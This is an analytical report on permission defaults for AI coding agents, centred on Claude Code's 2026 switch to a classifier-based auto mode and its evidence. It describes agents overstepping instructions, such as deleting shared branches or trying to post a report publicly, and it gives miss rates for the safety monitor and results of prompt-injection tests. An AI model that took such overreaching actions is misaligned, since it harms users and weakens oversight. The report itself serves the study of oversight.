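Suppose an attentive user would lose a working day, or 480 minutes, to a serious mistake. They should then keep the ask-first default only if they think that turning off the prompts adds at least a 1 in 120 chance of such a mistake each day. If they look ahead 20 working days, this daily threshold rises only slightly, to about 1 in 97. The minute it takes to switch soon stops mattering, and after that the user keeps the default mainly because of the perceived risk.

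Whether a user changes the default depends on how often the agent asks. Five prompts a day take 25 seconds, so by the third day, changing the setting saves more time than it takes. A present-biased user with β = 0.67 would still put it off, because they would act immediately only if the change saved about 30 seconds a day. With 60 prompts a day, it would save 300 seconds, so they would make the change immediately.

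### Why a permissive default lasts longer

People who keep a default that lets the agent act without asking risk an occasional loss, such as deleted work or a leaked password. If the chance of a serious loss were 1 in 1,000 per working day and repairing it took 20 working days, the expected loss would be 9.6 minutes per eight-hour day. An ask-first setting that prevented all such losses would save more time than the five minutes a day spent on its prompts.

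But after 100 working days, about 90% of users would have had no such loss. Any of them who judged the risk by their own experience would put it at zero and see only the five minutes a day that the prompts would take. They would see no reason to leave the default, even though leaving would be worth it.

An ask-first default interrupts the user 60 times a day, and the prompt may also offer a way to avoid future prompts, like the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code. Under a permissive default, a day without problems gives the user no reason to think about the setting. People are therefore more likely to leave an ask-first default than a permissive one.

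Reminders alone don't explain this, since the text messages at Roshan had little effect. A permission prompt differs from those messages because it interrupts the user's work, which makes keeping the default more burdensome.

The results for Roshan employees with no savings bonus come close to this pattern. About half of those with a preset of 5%, who had money taken from every salary payment, had stopped saving within two months. Only one of the 161 with a preset of zero had started. Yet when the company later required everyone to decide, 34% of this group chose to save. Many of them may have wanted to save all along without acting on it, although six months of hearing about the scheme could also have changed their minds.

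Employees with a preset of zero were more likely to leave it when staying cost them more. Over the whole study, 7% of those without a bonus changed their rate, compared with 31% of those with a 25% bonus and 60% of those with a 50% bonus. This fits the condition above, but the company had explained the amount of the bonus to each employee. Users rarely have such a figure for the harm an agent might do.

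Keeping a permissive default can be reasonable. If the loss would take only one working day to repair, the expected loss in the example falls to 29 seconds a day, and five minutes of prompts would take more time than they save. Goldin and Reck (2020) show in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that the best policy depends on why people stay with a default. It tends towards minimising the number who have to opt out if people stay because of a real preference, and towards making everyone choose if they stay by mistake. This makes a good default hard to set, because a record of who kept the default doesn't show why they kept it.

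### How banks undid a protective default

A default can also fail because a company wants people to leave it. The legal scholar Lauren Willis described such a case in *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults* (2013). In 2010, new American rules stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. By default, the bank would now decline a payment the account couldn't cover.

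Willis argued that banks could weaken everything that normally keeps people on a default. A bank can make opting in take a few seconds and keep raising the subject, which removes the effort of switching and the customer's inattention. It can recommend the service, and it can call it protection so that keeping the default feels like a loss. Willis also warned that the people who leave a protective default may be the ones it would help most. In her account, defaults are unlikely to hold when companies oppose them and have access to customers who find the decision confusing and lack clear preferences.

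The overdraft default also interrupted people, since a card declined in a shop is an immediate nuisance, while the fee it prevents would have come later. The case therefore doesn't show how many customers would have left the default without their bank's encouragement.

An agent's maker has even more access to its users than a bank has to its customers, because it designs and words the permission prompts and the settings menu. It also normally chooses the default, so it has no need to undermine one it dislikes. Willis's argument would matter most if a regulator required an ask-first default but let the maker decide how users could turn it off. The heaviest users would then see the most prompts and have the most reason to turn the default off, although their agents would also take the most actions that could go wrong.

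### How to test the asymmetry

None of these experiments involved an AI agent. There is good evidence that effort, inattention and the drawbacks of staying with a default affect whether people keep it, but the claim that they push agent users in one direction is an inference. Some causes could push the other way. A user who takes an ask-first default as a warning will see more risk in leaving it, and a user who has never tried automated review may underrate it, as many Google users underrated Bing.

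A maker could test the claim by randomly assigning new users to an ask-first default or to automated review, making it equally easy to switch from either, and recording when users switch. Within the ask-first group, it could vary the number of prompts by approving some harmless commands in advance. If interruptions drive people away from the ask-first default, users who see fewer prompts should keep it longer.

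Within the other group, some users could receive a weekly list of the risky actions their agent had taken or attempted. If inattention was keeping users on the default, those who get the list should leave it more often than those who don't. If they read an accurate list and stay anyway, they may prefer the setting. After a few months, the maker could require everyone to choose a setting, as Roshan did with its savings accounts, and count how many users in each group had been on a setting they didn't want.

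## What users of coding agents do with their permission settings

Until 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode unless the user or an administrator had changed the setting. Anthropic's records from before that date therefore show how people behaved under an ask-first default, but not what they would have done under a different one.

### Sessions without manual approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, in about 20% of their sessions. This share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions.

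These percentages are shares of sessions rather than users, so a rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of new users always turned approval off, or that every new user did so in one session out of five. The other 80% of sessions weren't all on the default settings, since a user can exempt many commands with allow rules and still approve a few by hand.

The rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% doesn't prove that individual users changed their habits. The sample included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and they also faced the most prompts. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but acknowledges that some of it may come from users changing the default setting, which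 made them approve each action.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, so they don't need to approve each step.

This is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also have set harder tasks that needed more input. An interruption can prevent a deletion only if the user is watching and reacts before the command runs.

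Interruptions are also rare compared with the number of actions. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message sets off around 10 actions on average. At that rate, users who interrupt 5% of turns interrupt about once every 200 actions, and those who interrupt 9% do so about once every 110.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because the staff average is measured per session over time, and the interruption rate comes from comparing turns between users with different amounts of experience.

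### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure Anthropic reported had risen to 97%. If the company measured both the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is careful, because a careful user will approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves even more, around 99% of the requests it receives. To find out whether people refuse the right commands, researchers have to show them some known to be dangerous, as Anthropic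 did with 1,053 paid testers before it changed the default.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands. But rejecting a plan can also be a way to ask for changes to a draft, whereas a command is often one small step in work the user has already requested.

The 97% also leaves out the people who disliked the prompts most, because anyone who always uses no-review mode never sees them. Someone who stays in Manual mode all day may contribute hundreds of prompts to the figure.

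### Allow rules and no-review mode

In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or uploads passwords.

Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the `python` one. The wording suggests that these are percentages of all active command-line users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection that prompts give against shell commands. If they are instead percentages of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users had removed that protection. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

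Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used no-review mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes users who once exempted a harmless test command, users who never let the agent ask for permission, and users who tried no-review mode and then went back to Manual.

The share of sessions that began in no-review mode was 25%. This measure describes current behaviour better, but it gives more weight to people who start many sessions. Suppose 10 out of 100 users always choose no-review mode and start 30 sessions a week each, while the other 90 never choose it and start 10 each. No-review mode would then account for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only 10% of users chose it.

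| Figure | What it counts | Ever or at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% rising to over 40% with full auto-approval | Sessions, grouped by the user's experience | At the time |
| 5% rising to 9% interrupted | Turns, grouped by the user's experience | At the time |
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | At the time |
| 39% rejected | Plans | At the time |
| 49.5% with an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | Written by June 2026 |
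| 62% with no-review mode or "don't ask again" | Users | Ever |
| 25% begun in no-review mode | Interactive sessions | At the time |

These percentages can't be meaningfully added together, even when they count similar things. The 49.5% and the 62% add up to more than 100%, so many users must be in both groups. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether allow rules saved by "don't ask again" count as rules the user wrote. Together, the two figures show only that at least 62% of users had loosened the default in some way.

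New users kept at least some control over approvals in about four out of five sessions, but most users had at some point loosened the ask-first default, if only with one click. Someone who exempts a few commands in one project is still in Manual mode, so a count of users in Manual mode would miss this change, even if one of the exemptions was as broad as the `python` rule.

### The same pattern at OpenAI

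OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff, even though Codex's boundary default prompts users for approval less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Codex works inside the company with a set of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode.

A "sizable minority" of staff had still allowed all commands beginning with `python`, which let them run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections turned off. Trębacz and colleagues also write that users switch to full access or approve commands they don't fully understand, but give no figures for either.

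They do report that most of the company's token usage in the Codex desktop app came from automated review. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and an agent that works for hours uses far more of them than one that answers a quick request. A few employees with long-running tasks could therefore account for most of the usage.

Both companies had a reason to publish evidence that people tire of prompts. OpenAI was promoting its new automated review, and Anthropic published its August figures in the announcement that made automated review the default. The February study argued against regulations that would require people to approve every action, though it didn't announce a new mode.

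### What programmers report

Surveys by outside researchers avoid this conflict of interest, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handled permission requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

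In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way (61%) as those who didn't (67%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who check the finished code carefully may therefore pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it.

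Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to report more approvals without close review. The amount of autonomy depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work, so no single preset is likely to suit everyone. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

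Only 27% of the same developers usually kept the tool's default model, and 73% chose models according to the difficulty of the task. Even people who often adjust their tools may pay less attention to permissions than to model choice, perhaps because a better model improves the result immediately.

The survey may not represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable responses. The survey ran in August and September 2026, so some of the 79% of respondents who used Claude Code may already have been on the new default.

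Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a larger survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in April, which found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This and Anthropic's finding that 62% of users had used no-review mode or clicked "don't ask again" can both be true, because someone who tried no-review mode once would count towards both figures. The Stack Overflow survey also covered other agents, including GitHub Copilot.

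Usage data from outside the AI companies is scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records to measure how much of each turn involved a person. The person was active for at most 30% of the time in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. This difference is partly due to how a turn is defined, since it ends when the user steps in. The records also don't show whether the user had changed any permissions.

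### Consumer agents and permissive defaults

All these figures come from coding agents or from surveys of people who work mainly in software. Some users of coding agents work in other fields, such as management or design, but they still work with files and commands. Someone who lets Muse manage their email may respond to permission prompts differently, and may find it harder to judge or undo what it has done.

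Anthropic has some data on other kinds of agents because outside companies build products on its models. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions these products took. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all actions, which Anthropic considers an upper limit because its classifier sometimes falsely detected human involvement. Anthropic couldn't link the actions to individual users or their settings, so the data doesn't show which users kept the default settings.

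*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a consumer's situation, in which participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes overreached. When the agent asked permission for actions that overreached, participants approved 40% to 67% of the requests, depending on how the study had set up their supervision. The groups didn't all see the same requests, so this range doesn't show how much the setup itself mattered. The results suggest that when requests are bad, people can refuse many more than the 3% refused in Claude Code, but still approve a large share.

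There is even less evidence about how many people switch away from a permissive default. Anthropic's August announcement, updated in October, gives no figure for users who went back to Manual mode after the default changed. The sessions that began in no-review mode don't answer this, because those users had chosen that mode themselves. Anthropic could find out from its own records or let others do so. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company gave three outside groups access to roughly 250,000 conversations, but these date from April and May 2026, before the change.

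## How Claude Code's default changed in August 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default in August. Its public argument for the mode also changed. In March, the company compared automated review with no review and with careful human review. In August, it compared automated review with the review an average user actually does.

### From option to preset

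Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23–27 March. At first only customers on Team plans could use it. An administrator also had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that terminal users had to launch Claude Code with a special option before switching modes.

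Anthropic removed these hurdles over the next two months. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Max subscribers got access on 16 April, and nobody needed the launch option after that. Pro subscribers got access in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). By then individual subscribers could turn on auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, but Manual mode was still the default.

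On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped counting the extra text the classifier processes against these customers' allowance. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect.

Enterprise customers kept Manual mode as the default for longer, as did developers who reach Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. Anthropic planned to switch these users within about a month, after giving their administrators time to review the change. It did not do so until 28 September, when it changed the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions "on every plan and provider". Enterprise programmers with no saved mode now also start in auto mode, unless an exception such as the HIPAA configuration applies.

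On 29 September, Anthropic extended the change by letting some unattended scripts start in auto mode, but by late November it had returned them to Manual.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change on their plans. In Cowork, its agent for work outside coding, Anthropic presets automatic approval for new tasks on Pro, Max and Team plans but not on Enterprise plans. The November entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* include no change to this. An Enterprise employee could therefore have automated review preset in Claude Code but not in Cowork.

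Anthropic noted in October that the data in its August announcement applied only to Claude Code. It had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it added no comparison with manual review for the other apps, where many users aren't programmers.

### Who had a say

How Anthropic treated a user depended on whether someone had already saved a starting mode.

| Saved starting mode | What happened to new sessions |
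|---|---|
| None | They started in auto mode, and a notice appeared the first time |
| Another mode, in the user's own settings | They kept that mode, and Claude Code asked once about switching |
| Another mode, fixed by an administrator | They kept that mode |

Claude Code showed users without a saved mode a notice about the change but did not ask whether they wanted it. In the terminal, the notice appears once at the top of the session. In VS Code, it stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it.

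Until August 2026, Manual mode was the default in Claude Code, so users who liked approving each command had no reason to save it in their settings. Their settings looked the same as those of users who had never heard of permission modes, and Anthropic moved both groups to auto mode. Vonk had chosen auto mode for himself before August, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he pointed out that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

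The new preset was stricter for some users. Those whose saved mode was no-review also saw the prompt to switch, and accepting it would add a check. Auto mode also sets aside very broad allow rules, like the `python` one described earlier, and sends those commands to the classifier. This restored a check that many users had removed.

If an administrator fixed Manual as the starting mode, members could still switch to auto mode during a session unless the administrator had also disabled auto mode. Enterprise administrators could also adopt the new default early. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the preset for all 550 employees. In Cowork, one setting controls whether members may use automatic approval, and another controls whether new tasks start with it.

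Since 26 August, permission prompts for shell commands in Manual mode have usually included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". One keystroke approves the command and changes the mode for the session. Someone who returns to Manual mode will therefore keep seeing this option, much as the bank customers in Willis's account kept hearing about overdraft cover. Anthropic describes no similar option to switch to Manual mode during an auto mode session.

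### What automated review missed in March

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent deletes them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

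The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first flagged, and takes time to reason about it. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
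| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage made the mode much less annoying, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number". That is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The company had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

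The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So people do sometimes stop dangerous actions, but the sample can't show how often, because Anthropic selected some of the cases on the basis of those refusals.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who used no-review mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action themselves. Anthropic intended the mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble.

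### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The August announcement relied most heavily on a new experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

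The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the results follow from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

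If either the tester or the classifier had been able to stop a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful on the commands the classifier missed, although there were only 116 of these, too few to estimate the 5% precisely.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing, and people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

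Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many testers didn't read the prompt, didn't recognise the danger or didn't care.

The participants had little reason to be careful. The files weren't theirs, a mistake wouldn't hurt them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer who sees a command that would delete their own company's database has much more reason to refuse it, so real users probably refuse dangerous commands more often than the participants did.

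Even if the study's 13.6% underestimates how often real users refuse, they would need to refuse about six and a half times as often to match auto mode's 89%. In the earlier experiment with a simulated consumer agent, participants refused between 33% and 60% of the requests that overreached, which is far more than 13.6% but still below 89%. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is only a rough check.

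The test may also have been easier for the classifier than real work. The dangerous command replaced an ordinary one, so it may have been unrelated to the tester's request. Overeager actions are harder to judge because they usually look like reasonable next steps. In March, auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands in this experiment. Anthropic had also changed the classifier between March and this experiment, so the difference may have more than one cause.

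The experiment didn't measure false alarms either, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best available figure for false alarms is the 0.4% from March, which comes from Anthropic's own employees. Customers with unusual systems may see more harmless actions blocked, because the classifier has less information about what they consider safe.

### Harm in flagged sessions

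Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

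Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence avoids the main weakness of the experiment, because the users had something to lose. But 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions. They don't show how often harm happened in all sessions, which also depends on how many sessions Anthropic's systems flagged:

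Harm found per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Suppose there were a million manual sessions and a million auto mode sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. The manual sessions would include 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the auto mode sessions would include 72. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions even though it had caused harm more often.

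The conclusion reverses if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic published neither flagging rate. Auto mode sessions might trigger more flags because the agent works for longer, or fewer because the classifier stops dangerous actions early. The number of serious cases that went unflagged is also unknown.

The two groups of users may also have differed. In May and June auto mode was still optional, and Pro subscribers only got it partway through May. The people who turned it on may have been more experienced or may have avoided using it on important systems. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by rolling out the new default at random, as in the test proposed earlier, and counting serious harm across all sessions and per hour of work.

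In addition, many users in the manual sessions had allow rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so part of the harm may have come from actions that no one checked. The comparison is fair as a measure of how Manual mode works in practice, but it gives little evidence of how well people do when they read every request.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests the improvements carried over to new attacks, though neither miss rate applies to ordinary use.

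Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access.

These results are better evidence about the models than about automated review. Without any review, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no room to lower that rate. In Codex, automated review made a much larger difference. The test also excluded the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

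Anthropic wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. It reported no manual review results from either outside company, so the comparison with people is based on the paid testers and the flagged sessions.

### Why Anthropic moved everyone who had not chosen

Anthropic argued that permission prompts no longer protected most users, who approved nearly all of them or had switched some of them off. Prompts also interrupted users' other work with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If most people in Manual mode were barely reviewing anything, a classifier that missed some dangerous actions could still make them safer.

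In one example Anthropic gave from its own use of auto mode, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. Anthropic's examples show that the classifier can prevent harm, but the company chose them, and they don't show how often the classifier fails.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons. Agents that don't wait for approval can work for hours, which makes its newer models more useful. At Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. They had chosen the mode themselves, though, so some of them may have been more productive anyway.

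The August decision is compatible with the March warning if few users are careful reviewers. On these measures, auto mode catches 83% to 89% of dangerous actions, which is more than any user who would refuse a smaller share. Testers refused only 13.6% on average, but they may have differed widely. If every tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing, auto mode would be an improvement for all of them. If about one in seven always refused and the rest never did, it would be worse for that one in seven.

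The experiment can't fully distinguish these possibilities because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The low refusal rate after 50 prompts suggests few testers stayed careful throughout a long session. But the careful users Anthropic had in mind in March were protecting their own systems, which no tester in the experiment was doing.

Anthropic published no new miss rate for the original 52 actions in August, so it isn't clear how much the classifier had improved on the cases that had worried the company most. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code used to ask before most such changes unless the user had exempted them, but under the new default, users have to know about this advice and act on it.

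Careful reviewers are probably more likely than other users to notice the change and switch back, which would limit the downside of moving them to the new default.

### Willison's partial agreement

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, responded to the announcement on 8 August. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. But he pointed out that auto mode had failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

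Willison worried more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files. An agent has no reason to repeat an accident in a more harmful form, but an attacker can keep looking for cases that a classifier misses. A high average success rate is therefore less reassuring against attackers than against accidents.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Trajectory Labs had kept its scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the test more credible, but Anthropic had commissioned the test and announced the results. Researchers who choose their own attacks and publish whatever they find would provide stronger confirmation. Willison himself looked for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety would depend less on a reviewer.

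### OpenAI's different default

OpenAI had similar evidence that people tire of prompts and had built its own automated reviewer. It still uses a boundary default in Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app, relying first on a sandbox and then on the user.

In March, Anthropic had called sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance". Each new ability needs its own configuration, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Claude Code's default therefore gives the agent wider access and relies on a model to spot dangerous actions. OpenAI's default causes some interruptions, but it sets a limit that still works when nobody is paying attention.

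No published test shows which default is safer. Trajectory Labs tested Codex with automated review and with full access, but not with its preset. If OpenAI's users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would approve most dangerous requests, even if they saw few prompts. OpenAI's sandbox would still restrict the actions that never triggered a request. But an action that Anthropic's classifier wrongly allows can affect anything the agent can reach, unless the user has added a sandbox.

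## How much of a user's risk the default decides

A default affects a user's risk only if they would have ended up on a different setting under a different default. A programmer who always switches to automated review, for example, faces the same risk whatever the default is. How much risk the maker decides across all users therefore depends on how many of them end up on a different setting because of the default, and on how much harm each setting allows.

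### Whose exposure changes

Suppose an agent's maker has to choose either permission prompts or automated review as the default. Some users would turn the prompts off, and others would switch to prompts if automated review were the default. Default-takers would keep either setting. If every user fits one of these descriptions, the default changes exposure to risk only for the default-takers.

Data from a single preset can't show how many default-takers there are. When prompts are the preset, the people who still have them include both default-takers and users who would have picked prompts themselves. Separating them takes figures from both presets:

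Default-takers = share with prompts when prompts are preset − share with prompts when automated review is preset

The 37% estimate for default-takers in the American retirement plan came from a subtraction like this. For Claude Code, the second number is missing because Anthropic's announcement included no figure for users who switched back to Manual mode.

Agents also complicate the split because they have more than two settings. Someone who leaves an ask-first default because the prompts take too much time may go straight to no-review mode. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. An engineer who would bypass the checks under an ask-first default, but would keep automated review if that were the default, isn't strictly a default-taker, but the default still changes their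 risk.

### The exposure formula

The expected harm across all users in a year is:

H = N × Σₛ (pₛ × aₛ × mₛ × Lₛ)

N is the number of users. For each setting s, pₛ is the share of users on it, aₛ is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts per user, mₛ is the fraction of those actions the check fails to stop, and Lₛ is the average loss from an action that gets through. Σ means the sum over all settings. One user's exposure on setting s is aₛ × mₛ × Lₛ.

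Changing the preset directly changes only p. It can also raise a, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval does more work in a day. L can differ between settings too, because the average loss is higher when a check misses the most damaging actions than when it misses only minor ones.

### A worked example

This example uses 1,000 hypothetical users who each meet one dangerous command a year. It takes its rates for prompts and automated review from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and automated review stopped 89%. No-review mode stops none. All the user shares in the table are assumptions.

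| Setting | Commands that get through | Users, prompts preset | Harmful commands | Users, automated review preset | Harmful commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 86.4% | 600 | 518 | 50 | 43 |
| Automated review | 11% | 150 | 17 | 800 | 88 |
| No review | 100% | 250 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 785 | 1,000 | 281 |

Under these assumptions, presetting automated review prevents 504 of the 785 harmful commands, or 64%.

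The simplest explanation of the two sets of shares is that 550 users keep whatever default they are given and another 100 use no-review mode only to escape the prompts. The first group accounts for 415 of the prevented commands and the second for 89. The remaining 350 users choose the same setting under either preset, so 210 dangerous commands still get through to them each year. Most of these come from the 150 people who always use no-review mode.

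For a user who keeps the default, the expected number of harmful commands falls 87%, from 0.86 to 0.11 a year. The total across all users falls by a smaller percentage because some don't keep the default. The total also depends heavily on the assumed share who do, since about 75 harmful commands a year are prevented for every 100 of them.

The figure of one dangerous command a year is arbitrary. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial by the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the denied actions were dangerous. If the frequency were ten a year for everyone, both totals would be ten times as high and the preset would still prevent 64%.

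The example also overstates how much prompts protect users. It assumes that users with prompts on see every dangerous command, but allow rules let some commands skip the prompt.

### When the gain shrinks or disappears

If a careful reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous commands keeps the new preset, their expected number of harmful commands more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.11 a year.

This loss may not show in the total. Suppose 79 of the 550 users who keep the default catch 95% of harmful commands and the other 471 approve everything. Their average catch rate is still about 13.6%, so the preset still appears to prevent 504 harmful commands. But under the preset, the 79 careful users would together let through about five more harmful commands a year, while the other 471 would let through about 419 fewer.

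A typical user who accepts the default loses the entire gain if automated review leads the agent to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions (0.864 / 0.11 = 7.9). The gain also disappears if the actions that get through each do eight times as much harm, or if there are twice as many and each does four times as much. Code changes increased by only 25% among auto mode users at Anthropic's business customers, but they are a poor measure of dangerous actions, since an agent that works overnight can attempt many things that never end up in a code change. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with automated review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

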